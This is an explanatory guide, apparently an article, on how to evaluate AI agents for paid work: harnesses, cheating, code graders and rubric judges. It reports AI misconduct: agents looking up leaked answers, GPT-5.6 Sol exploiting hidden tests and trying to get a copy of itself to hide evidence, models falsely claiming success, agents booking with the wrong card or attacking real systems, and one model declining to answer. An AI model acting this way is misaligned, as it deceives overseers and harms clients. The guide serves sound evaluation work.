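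Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort, which ought to help, lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. They also found that earlier work had run four or more of the models on their list in the same harness for only two of their nine tests. Many older comparisons between models therefore partly measured differences between harnesses. An evaluator with money for extra runs should try a second harness on a few dozen tasks before concluding that a model can't do the work.

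Tasks that rely on the web change even if the harness stays the same. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research. Brand and Burnham tested the links in the public set and found dead ones in two tasks. About 5 per cent of tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though it were still to come, so an agent that attempts it today can look up what happened. Dead links make tasks harder and passed dates make them easier, but the two errors won't reliably cancel out. Saving copies of the necessary pages would solve the problem of dead links. The evaluator has to deal with passed dates by restricting the search to older pages or updating the task.

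### Agents that write the evaluation

Coding agents can write much of the code that runs the tasks, checks the results and reports them, but they make mistakes that are easy to overlook. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo et al., 2026) describes EvalAgent, a system built at Amazon, and reports how often its evaluations worked. The agents it evaluates are small programs for jobs such as planning trips, searching for hotels or answering questions about a PDF. The user supplies the agent's source code and a request, which can be as vague as "evaluate this agent".

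EvalAgent works in six stages. It plans what to measure, writes test cases, adds logging to the agent being tested, runs that agent to collect transcripts, writes and runs the evaluation code, and produces a report. At each stage it loads what Zhou and colleagues call skills, which are written instructions, templates and reusable code. It also looks up the current documentation of the software libraries it uses, because libraries change faster than models are retrained.

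The main measure, Eval@1, is the share of cases in which the evaluation code runs without errors and gives meaningful results on the first attempt. The second condition is needed because worthless code often runs without errors. Zhou and colleagues count an evaluation as a failure if it scores every run zero, uses invented data instead of real transcripts, or treats the agent's own answer as the correct one. They tested 20 agents with two requests each, one vague and one specific, for 40 cases in total.

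| How Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evaluation | Cases that worked | Eval@1 |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no tools | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Coding agent that planned first, without skills | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Coding agent that read only the source code | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| EvalAgent | 26 of 40 | 65% |

The rise from 17.5 to 65 per cent is therefore a comparison with a model that had no tools and one chance to write everything. A fairer measure of what the skills add is the rise from 30 to 65 per cent over an ordinary coding agent that plans its work. Zhou and colleagues say that the 60 per cent for the agent that read only source code is inflated by evaluations that ran on dummy test code instead of the agent's real behaviour. Eval@1 is supposed to exclude such evaluations, so their inclusion suggests that the people checking them found it hard to decide which ones to exclude.

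Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures occurred because a function that one library needed was missing. Zhou and colleagues estimate that fixing this would raise Eval@1 to 87.5 per cent. Errors like this stop the program, so the evaluator notices them immediately.

Errors that are easy to miss are more dangerous. One coding agent without skills wrote an evaluation that scored travel itineraries by looking for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Another planned for expert review on a scale of 1 to 5, but its code searched for keywords instead. Keyword counting appeared in 35 to 75 per cent of the evaluations written by the simpler methods and in 20 per cent of EvalAgent's.

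Eval@1 does not measure whether an evaluation reaches the right verdict. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those of the planning agent without skills in 79.5 per cent of comparisons, but the evaluation they preferred could still be wrong. In evaluations on economically valuable tasks, an agent can safely write code that moves files, records costs or retries failed requests, because faults there usually show up quickly. Before using any scoring code the agent has written, the evaluator should run it on the reference deliverable, an empty file and a copy of that deliverable with a serious mistake added, and reject the code if all three get the same score.

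### What to look for in a transcript

Someone grading the golf club's PDF can't tell whether the agent wrote it or downloaded most of it, but the transcript shows which. Kapoor and colleagues found several such hidden problems when they analysed the transcripts from four of their nine tests.

A score can be too low because a tool returned errors throughout the run or because the instructions discouraged a correct answer. The instructions in one of the tests told agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes declined to answer even after finding the information it needed. From the deliverable alone, the model's research would have looked poor.

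Leaked answers inflate scores. Kapoor and colleagues saw agents search Hugging Face for the test and look up the correct answer. In another case, a harness for customer service tasks leaked test data to the agent. The team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs and had to exclude the results.

GDPval has the same risk. Its public tasks are on Hugging Face, and evaluators who use Inspect's upload option put finished deliverables there too. Artificial Analysis gives its agents web search for these tasks, so an agent could find another system's work. The Remote Labor Index blocks a list of pages for projects whose original results are online, but Brand and Burnham warn that archives and other sites may hold copies. Evaluators can reduce the risk by blocking the pages they know about and searching the transcripts for visits to others that hold the results.

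Transcripts also reveal harm that doesn't show in the deliverable. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, for example, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a client would care about even if the itinerary was perfect.

The evaluator should decide in advance how each kind of problem affects the score. It is sensible to repeat a run if the provider's API failed, to repair a task and repeat it for every system if a link was dead, and to count a run as a failure if the agent looked up the answer. Without such rules, the evaluator may be tempted to read only the failed runs and repeat those that can be blamed on something other than the agent. Scores can then only go up, because nobody checks the successful runs for leaked answers.

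### Having models read the transcripts first

Kapoor and colleagues' transcripts of 21,730 runs are too long for people to read in full. They contain more than 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 115,000 per run. Much of that may be repetition, because a harness often resends the earlier conversation with each request, but even a tenth would be too much to read.

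Language models can do the first reading of the transcripts. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool that the research organisation Transluce introduced in March 2025. The evaluator describes a behaviour in ordinary language, such as searching for the answer online, and a language model looks for it in the transcripts. A person can then read the passages it finds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites Docent along with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool from Meridian Labs. Artificial Analysis goes further in one of its coding tests, giving a run a score of zero if an automated scanner flags it for looking up the solution.

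How much work this saves depends on the scanner's errors. Suppose an evaluator has 660 runs and 33 of them involve cheating. A scanner that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other runs would flag about 61 transcripts, about half of them wrongly. Reading 61 transcripts instead of 660 saves a lot of work, but scoring the flagged runs as zero without reading them would wrongly give zero to about 31 runs without cheating.

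The missed cases are harder to measure. In this example, three are among the 599 unflagged transcripts, and a person who read 60 of those at random would probably find none. A better test is to add transcripts known to contain cheating and count how many the scanner flags. These should include subtle cases, because a scanner that detects only obvious cheating, such as an agent announcing its plan to cheat, would otherwise look more accurate than it is.

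### How much depends on counting cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result depended heavily on how cheating was treated. METR measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it. To estimate the time horizon, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes and failures.

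METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness.

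| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on a few very long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which left little data for fitting the curve. METR does not consider any of the three figures reliable. It instead used other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

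Each treatment also has its own bias. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable because the model didn't do the work as instructed, but it can understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as success rewards a model for defeating the test. Leaving the runs out makes the model look better if models cheat mostly on tasks they find hard, because it removes those tasks from the results.

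An average over many tasks is less sensitive to how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a system attempts 220 tasks, succeeds honestly on 100, cheats on 20 and fails the other 100. Its score is 45.5 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those runs out and 54.5 per cent if they count as successes. A difference of 9 points can still reverse the order of two systems with similar scores. For paid work, counting cheating as failure is the natural choice because the client wanted the work done. The evaluator should also publish the number of runs with cheating next to the score.

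Evaluators can prevent some cheating. METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so the brief should state plainly what is off limits. The tests used for grading should also be out of the agent's reach. The coding benchmark Terminal-Bench, for example, grades work in a separate container that the agent can't enter. Evaluators also have to confine the agent to its test environment, because in 2026 several misconfigured evaluations let agents reach and attack real organisations' systems.

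Transcript review may become less reliable as models improve. For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, which many outside evaluators don't get. The model misbehaved quite openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that people had noticed. But METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and in some incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to make another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if a future model's transcripts look much cleaner, the model may have learned to avoid detection.

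## Grading results with code

Once a run is known to be valid, code can grade the deliverable by comparing an answer with a known value, running tests on software the agent wrote, or inspecting the records of a simulated workplace after the agent has finished. The code checks only what its writer thought of, so it can pass poor work or fail good work that took an unexpected form.

### Comparing an answer with a known value

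When a task has one right answer, the hard part is deciding which submissions count as equal to it. If the answer is 12.84 per cent, an agent might submit 12.84%, 12.84 or 0.1284, and all three are right unless the task asked for a particular form.

AA-AnalystAgent, a data analysis test from Artificial Analysis, grades answers with a model judge and a program. It has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, and a person wrote the reference answer to each. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, first grades every answer using written rules on rounding and units. The program then passes any answer whose number equals the reference, in the same units and at the precision the question asks for, even if the judge rejected it. If the program can't confirm a match, the judge's verdict stands.

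An agent rarely arrives at a figure such as 64,792.45 by accident, so a match with the expected answer is strong evidence that the agent is correct. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of an error, since the agent may have rounded sensibly or written the amount in thousands. A program that failed every mismatch would reject many good answers.

Wrongful rejections also lower scores unusually sharply in this test, because a question counts only if the system answers it correctly in all five attempts. If the judge wrongly rejected 2 per cent of correct answers at random, a system that never made a mistake would score 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. The program prevents these errors where the match is clear, but it does not catch wrong answers that the judge accepts, so it can only raise scores. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first at 62.5 per cent,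 or 50 of the 80 questions.

No comparison helps if the reference answer is wrong. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) notes that audits have often found wrong answers in the keys of tests where models write database queries. A second person should work out each answer without seeing the first person's. Rechecking the key is also worthwhile when several strong systems agree on a different answer.

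### Running tests on submitted software

The evaluator grades a program by running it and checking what it does. Many different programs can do the same job, so comparing a program's text with a reference would reject most good solutions.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects, uses tests to grade the code a model writes. As Epoch AI explains, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code as it was before a developer fixed the problem. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests, all of which must pass. "Fail-to-pass" tests, which failed before the developer's fix, check whether the patch solves the problem. "Pass-to-pass" tests, which already passed before the fix, check whether the patch broke anything else.

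### Inspecting a simulated workplace

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) applies the same two ideas to office work. Its developer, Zapier, sells software that connects business applications. Zapier had language models generate tasks from patterns in its customers' workflows, and built simulated versions of 47 applications, such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Every task requires the agent to change a record that code can check. If a task calls for judgement, for example about how promising a sales lead is, the agent has to record its decision in a field, such as a score or a status.

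Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks from this set. Each one goes as follows:

1. The software creates a small company with emails, spreadsheets and customer records, some of them outdated or misleading.
2. The agent receives a single instruction and can't ask questions.
3. The agent looks up which requests each application accepts and sends the ones it needs. These requests read or change the simulated records.
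4. The run ends when the agent stops or reaches 50 turns.
5. Code tests the final records against the task's assertions, which are statements that are either true or false of those records.

The grader ignores the agent's closing message because that message is often wrong. Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 declared success in 72 per cent of its failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91 per cent.

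Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* walks through one task, in which the agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right teams. The customer database contains two other deals with almost the same name, the spreadsheet of exchange rates includes an old rate, and the rules on whom to notify are in an email. Three assertions check that the correct deal has the status "won" and that two teams received the right details. The other three check that three other teams received no notice.

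The 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA have nearly 12,000 assertions, or about 18 each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Some assertions are objectives, which are false at the start and which the agent must make true. Others are guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. Without guardrails, an agent could satisfy any assertion that the right person received a message by emailing everyone in the company. A task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail or the task ends in an error. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives the agent completed.

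### Scoring an invoice task by hand

Suppose a supplier called Harlow Print emails an invoice for $4,300, dated 1 October and payable within 30 days. The agent has to enter it in the accounts and post its number and amount in the finance channel. A policy spreadsheet says that invoices above $4,000 need a manager's approval before payment. The evaluator writes four objectives:

- The accounts contain a bill for $4,300 from Harlow Print.
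- The bill's due date is 31 October.
- The bill's status is "awaiting approval".
- A message in the finance channel contains the invoice number and the amount.

There are also three guardrails:

- The accounts show no scheduled payment to Harlow Print.
- The record of another supplier, Harlow Printing, is the same as before.
- The company's general channel has no new messages.

The table scores four possible runs under three rules.

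| What the agent does | Objectives completed | Guardrails broken | Artificial Analysis' rule | Every assertion must hold | Share of all seven assertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correctly | 4 of 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaves the amount out of the message | 3 of 4 | 0 | 75% | 0% | 86% |
| Everything, but also schedules the payment | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 43% |
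| Average | | | 44% | 25% | 79% |

The last rule is the worst, because it penalises an unapproved payment no more than a missing detail and gives 43 per cent to an agent that does nothing. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open model, describes removing credit for such "freebies" from AutomationBench scores.

Zapier's own leaderboard requires every assertion to hold, on the grounds that businesses don't want partly completed workflows. Artificial Analysis' rule gives credit for partial progress, so scores can improve before a system completes whole tasks. But it penalizes a harmless post in the wrong channel as much as an unapproved payment. Evaluators who use this rule should publish the number and type of violations next to the score. Ranking systems by violations alone isn't useful, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a guardrail.

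The choice of rule also affects the scores of real systems. When Artificial Analysis launched its version, *AutomationBench-AA*, in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 73 per cent of objectives but scored 48.6 per cent after the penalty for broken guardrails. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has since ranked first, completing about 94 per cent of objectives and scoring 79.3 per cent. Under Zapier's stricter rule, the best system scored 9.9 per cent in April 2026. The best scores in the six business areas now range from 43 to 68 per cent, though Zapier has also revised the tasks since its first release.

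### Checking databases and consequences

EnterpriseOps-Gym, from the business software company ServiceNow, checks results with database queries. Artificial Analysis' version has 1,117 tasks in areas such as human resources, customer service and IT support. Each run gets its own copy of a database filled with invented records. After the agent finishes, the harness saves the database's final state and runs the task's queries on it.

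If the task is to pass a fault report to the network team, one query might search for that report under the team's name, which should return one result. Another might search for changes to any other report, which should return none. The real queries also check whether the agent had permission for its actions and followed the required process. A task counts as a success only if every query returns the expected result. Artificial Analysis gives the agent the tools each task requires, so the score is little evidence of whether an agent could find them itself. AutomationBench does test this.

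Both evaluations need someone to specify the correct end state. This is hard when many actions would be acceptable, such as different ways of dividing a budget for courier bonuses. Argo-Bench, which has 210 data analysis tasks, instead scores such actions by their consequences in a simulator, so nobody has to list every acceptable action. The agent sees a company database with 235 tables but not the simulator's underlying facts, such as which accounts are fraudulent. The quality of the grades depends on how well the simulator models the consequences of each action.

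### Tests that accept bad work

A patch can pass every test and still be unusable, because tests rarely cover documentation, style or ease of maintenance. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares passing tests with being usable on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues took the original developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed them 38 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

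METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged none good enough to merge into the project. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't do what the issue asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, but describes its estimates as very rough. Both projects also have unusually high standards.

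A later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used reviewers who actually decide whether to merge pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a model or a person had written each patch.

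The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent approval gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 points lower than scores based on tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Because it is based on 47 patches, the 68 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR does not include in its confidence intervals.

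The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current systems.

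To find tests that accept bad work, the evaluator should have an expert review a random sample of the deliverables that passed. The resulting error rate can also help correct the score. Before launch, the evaluator can more cheaply test the grader on work that ought to fail, such as a run in which the agent emails everyone. To find such weaknesses, Shepard and Salimans trained models to maximise their AutomationBench scores, looked at the shortcuts the models found, and tightened the grading.

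In a simulated workplace, the evaluator can also list every record that changed during a run and compare the list with the changes the task required. This catches side effects that nobody wrote a guardrail for.

Experts find some faults that can't be written as tests. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding evaluation by the AI company Cognition, combines hidden tests with a rubric that a model judge applies. A patch that fails any criterion marked as blocking scores zero even if it passes all the tests.

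### Tests that reject good work

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least 59.4 per cent of those audited, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The share in the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which were the most likely to be faulty. But even if the other 362 were sound, the share would be 16 per cent, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent.

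OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which makes overly strict tests more misleading. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce details that the tests check but that are missing from the description, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail because it omits them. OpenAI has estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, are broken.

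*Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) treats OpenAI's post and METR's study of maintainers as part of one pattern, but the errors they describe have opposite effects, since tests that are too strict make scores too low and tests that miss faults make them too high. METR also looked for tests that wrongly rejected good patches, and found them in only one of the 27 problems it checked. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because a test can be too strict even if most of the patches that fail it are bad. The sample is also small enough that the true rate could be as high as about 19 per cent.

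Good work can fail for reasons unrelated to the test code. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of 89 tasks. Nine had depended on outside software or services that later changed, and eight had given agents too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. In another, the instructions specified one dialect of a database language, but the tests required a different one. After the repairs, the score of one combination of agent and model rose by 12.1 per cent, and no task remained unsolved.

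Exact text matching creates a similar risk in office tasks. In one AutomationBench example, the agent must tell a Slack channel that it has created a task for a fire drill. An assertion requires the message to contain "Due: 2026-02-18". Zapier publishes the example in simplified form, so the full version may specify this format. If it doesn't, an agent that writes "due 18 February" fails despite giving the right date.

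The basic check is to run a correct solution through the grader and confirm that it passes. *AgentOrch* (2026), which describes an evaluation built from real business workflows, reports doing this for every task variant. Four people also compared the written descriptions with the original workflows, and about 57 per cent of the descriptions needed rewriting after the first round. Shepard and Salimans instead gave models hints about which requests to send. Even small models then scored about 80 to 100 per cent, which suggests most of the tasks are solvable.

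A grader that passes one good solution may still fail others, so the evaluator should ask two or three experts who have seen only the brief to do the task, then run the grader on all their work. After launch, the most useful failures to read are on tasks that every strong system fails. The evaluator should also rerun the reference solutions before each new round of testing, since the software a task depends on may have changed.

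## Grading against a rubric with a language model

Unlike code, a language model can often judge whether a legal memo explains a risk correctly, provided that an expert has written down what a correct explanation contains. The expert writes the rubric once, and the model applies it to every deliverable. Experts wrote about 1,950 criteria for APEX-Agents, and in the first round of testing a model judge used them to give about 125,000 verdicts.

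The judge has a narrower job than an expert valuing a company, because it only has to check whether the answer contains the value in the criterion. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested how much a rubric helps in grading exam answers. Given a rubric, small models with little reasoning gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and the choice of judge accounted for only 0.2 per cent of the variation in scores. Without a rubric, the judges gave higher scores and agreed less with each other. The official answer was by far the most useful part of the rubric, and much paid work doesn't have one. The result therefore applies best to work where an expert can say in advance what the deliverable must contain.

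### Rewriting a vague criterion

Suppose a tenant asks a lawyer whether it can leave its office lease early. The lease lets the tenant leave from 1 March 2027 if it gives six months' written notice and pays a fee of two months' rent. A later amendment raises the fee to three months' rent, and the rent is $12,000 a month. A first draft of the rubric might have a single criterion: "The memo analyses the tenant's right to leave accurately and thoroughly." Two lawyers could disagree about what counts as thorough, and a model judge would have to work out the right answer from the lease by itself. The expert can replace it with these criteria:

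- The memo gives 1 March 2027 as the earliest date on which the tenant can leave.
- It says that the tenant must give notice in writing.
- It gives 1 September 2026 as the last day for notice.
- It gives the fee as three months' rent or $36,000.
- It does not present two months' rent as the current fee.

Each criterion states the fact the judge has to look for, and the fourth lists two acceptable ways of stating it. The fifth fails a memo that quotes both fees and leaves the client to guess between them. A memo could meet all five criteria and still not give its advice until page nine, so the expert could add a criterion that the advice must appear in the first paragraph. A pairwise comparison is better for judging whether the memo would convince the client.

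*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests for a finished rubric. The reference answer must meet every criterion, and a deliberately bad answer must fail the criterion the task was built around. For the lease, the bad answer would be a memo that overlooks the amendment.

An expert who wants to reward partial success can usually do it more reliably by splitting a criterion in two than by adding a middle grade such as "partly met". In *DRBench Pro* (2026), an evaluation of research reports, three model judges were tested on 3,695 verdicts, and all three agreed better with human-reviewed labels when there were only two grades. Part of that improvement is automatic, because merging the middle grade with another removes any disagreement between the two.

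### What the judge reads in APEX-Agents and GDP.pdf

The judge for APEX-Agents is Gemini 3 Flash at a low reasoning setting. For each criterion, another model first selects the item to grade, such as a message or an edited spreadsheet, using a label that the expert attached to the criterion. Software then extracts the contents of any files. The judge receives the criterion, the brief, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, and returns "met" or "not met" with a short explanation. It isn't given the transcript, so an agent gets no credit for good reasoning that didn't reach the deliverable. In its own version, Artificial Analysis gives the judge the agent's final answer and the differences between the files before and after the run.

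Mercor uses the all-pass score because the experts included only requirements essential to completing the task. The choice of score makes a large difference. Vidgen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash, the best system in their first round, met 39.5 per cent of the criteria on an average task but met all of them in only 24.0 per cent of its runs.

GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 questions that professionals in ten fields wrote about documents from their own work, such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. The documents total 4,592 pages, and the rubrics have 1,275 criteria, about 13 per question. Surge kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it, so low scores are partly due to this selection.

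The judge for GDP.pdf grades one criterion at a time, without the source document or the reference answer. Garre and colleagues withhold the reference answer so that it can't anchor the judge's verdict. The judge can grade without either text because the criteria already contain the necessary facts, but it can't detect a false statement about the document unless a criterion covers that point.

Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* gives an example of a nearly complete answer that failed. The question asks which subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, are associated with mutations in a particular gene. The rubric has 11 criteria, four of which each require one common feature of the main subtype, such as easy bruising. Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of them. It failed the other one because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype, which the criterion didn't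 allow. The answer therefore earned 91 per cent with partial credit and zero under all-pass scoring. All-pass scoring gives zero for any missed criterion, whether a doctor might consider the mistake minor or serious.

Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with an all-pass score of 33.4 per cent over five attempts at each question. Surge's own ranking had a top score of 30.7 per cent in July 2026. The scores are not directly comparable, because Surge sends the original PDF to each model's provider, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text and page images itself, and the two use different judges.

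### Harvey's legal tasks

A legal deliverable often has to cover many separate points, so its rubric is much longer. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* describes a sample task from the company Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. In the task, a fictional buyer is acquiring a software company for $458 million. The agent has to review eight important contracts and other documents, find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. Harvey planted nine legal issues in the documents and wrote 57 criteria to cover them.

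Artificial Analysis runs 120 private tasks from this benchmark, five in each of 24 areas of law. Their rubrics have between 44 and 90 criteria, with a median of 55. After an agent hands in its deliverables, the grading goes as follows:

1. The software checks which files exist. If the agent produced none of the files that a criterion applies to, the criterion fails without reaching a judge.
2. Three model judges, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, each mark every remaining criterion pass or fail.
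3. The task's all-pass score is the share of judges that passed every criterion, so it can be zero, a third, two thirds or one.
4. A "lister" model searches the deliverable for false statements and quotes evidence for each.
5. A "skeptic" model checks each suspected falsehood against the same case documents. It upholds the finding, dismisses it or merges it with another, and decides whether it is minor or material.
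6. If at least one material hallucination remains, the task scores zero.

The judges are also instructed to ignore any text in the deliverable meant to influence the verdict. Otherwise, an agent might gain marks by addressing the judge instead of doing the work. The instruction alone can't guarantee that a judge will ignore such text.

Artificial Analysis added the search for hallucinations in version 1.1, which it built with Harvey. Harvey had asked legal experts to choose between pairs of deliverables. When both were otherwise comprehensive, hallucinations were one of the main reasons the experts preferred one over the other. A rubric can check for the mistakes its writer expects, such as quoting the old fee in the lease, but nobody can list every false statement a model might invent. A memo on the software acquisition could meet all 57 criteria and still warn the board about a contract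 clause that doesn't exist.

The check covers statements that contradict the case documents, material attributed to a document that doesn't contain it, and specific claims about the case with no basis in the record. It does not cover case law, statutes or legal doctrine. A memo that cites an invented court decision could still get full marks if no criterion deals with the citation.

A finding counts only if the skeptic agrees, because one wrong finding can erase the credit for a deliverable that met every criterion. But the skeptic can also dismiss real hallucinations. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra has the fewest material hallucinations, at 0.03 per task, or about four in 120 tasks, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI developed both models, as well as GPT-6 Sol, which Artificial Analysis found effective for this check. The low counts may reflect better work, but experts would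 have to read some of the deliverables to rule out that the checker overlooks the kinds of mistakes OpenAI's models make. The count also excludes abandoned and unreadable submissions, so a system that gives up on difficult tasks can look more truthful than it is, although those tasks score zero and lower its headline score.

Scores from different versions of this benchmark are easy to confuse. Artificial Analysis's article on the original version listed Claude Fable 5 first, with an all-pass score of 14.2 per cent, but that score isn't directly comparable with current results. Vals AI, another company that tests models, uses Harvey's harness and grading protocol with some improvements, and warns that its results aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis.

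### How small grading errors add up

All-pass scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 1 per cent of the criteria that a deliverable meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect deliverable graded on 55 criteria passes only if the judge makes no mistakes, which has a probability of 0.99⁵⁵, or about 58 per cent.

Three judges can do much better if the evaluator takes a majority vote on each criterion. A met criterion is then marked as failed only if at least two judges get it wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about one in 3,400. The table shows how often a perfect deliverable would pass with rubrics of different lengths.

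| Criteria in the rubric | One judge | Majority of three on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (about the average for APEX-Agents) | 96% | 99.9% |
| 13 (about the average for GDP.pdf) | 88% | 99.6% |
| 55 (median for Harvey's tasks) | 58% | 98% |
| 90 (longest of Harvey's rubrics) | 40% | 97% |

Wrongly passing a criterion distorts all-pass scores less than wrongly failing one. A deliverable that misses three criteria passes only if the judge wrongly passes all three. If the judge has an independent 1 per cent chance of making that error on each criterion, this happens once in a million cases. Random errors therefore lower the all-pass scores of good systems much more than they raise those of poor systems.

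The benefit of using three judges depends on when the evaluator combines their verdicts. Artificial Analysis checks whether each judge passed the whole rubric, then averages the three results. If each judge passes a perfect deliverable 58 per cent of the time, the average is also 58 per cent, so the score is steadier but still too low. A majority vote on the three overall results would raise it only to 61 per cent. To get the 98 per cent in the table, the evaluator has to take a majority vote on each criterion before applying the all-pass rule. But two judges that miss a real fault can then outvote one that detects it.

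Artificial Analysis also reports how often deliverables would pass if they could miss one or two criteria. With the same error rate, a perfect deliverable graded on 55 criteria would pass about 90 per cent of the time if it could miss one and about 98 per cent of the time if it could miss two. A pass rate that rises sharply when misses are allowed can therefore be a sign of grading errors, but it can also mean that the deliverables have one or two real faults each. A person has to read some of the near misses to tell which.

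### Why judges' errors are not independent

The APEX-Agents judge's errors probably cluster in work that states a correct answer in an unexpected way or only just meets a criterion. Compared with experts' grades, the judge wrongly failed 4 of 212 met criteria (1.9 per cent) and wrongly passed 7 of 535 unmet ones (1.3 per cent). Vidgen and colleagues then ran it on the reference deliverables for all 480 tasks. If it failed met criteria at random 1.9 per cent of the time, it should have made about 37 mistakes there, but it made none. The likely reason is that experts wrote the criteria and the reference deliverables together, so the wording matches.

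A single judge can look better than in the table if its errors cluster in a few tasks. With 120 tasks of 55 criteria each, a 1 per cent error rate means 66 mistakes among 6,600 criteria. If all 66 fall in 12 badly worded rubrics, perfect deliverables still pass on the other 108 tasks, or 90 per cent of the set. But every system then fails those 12 tasks in every run, however good its work is.

A panel helps less when its judges share errors. Three models can misread the same ambiguous criterion, or receive the same faulty extract from a spreadsheet. Suppose each judge still has an error rate of 1 per cent, but all three share half of their errors. A majority vote would then pass a perfect deliverable with 55 criteria about 76 per cent of the time instead of 98. If they shared all their errors, the vote would not help.

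*FinResearchBench II* (2026) suggests that language models often disagree with one another for the same reasons that human graders do. Three financial analysts and a panel of three models applied criteria to financial reports, giving 4,052 verdicts each. The models disagreed among themselves on 616 verdicts, and the analysts also disagreed on 371 of these (60 per cent). Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the criteria or the reports, and adding another model won't fix an unclear criterion.

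The same study therefore keeps only criteria on which the three models agree. This loses some good ones, since the analysts agreed with one another on the other 245. An evaluator with a small set of tasks can instead have a panel of models grade some pilot deliverables and ask experts to rewrite the criteria on which the models disagree. Criteria on which all the models make the same mistake show up only when experts also grade some of the work.

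### One prompt for the whole rubric or one for each criterion

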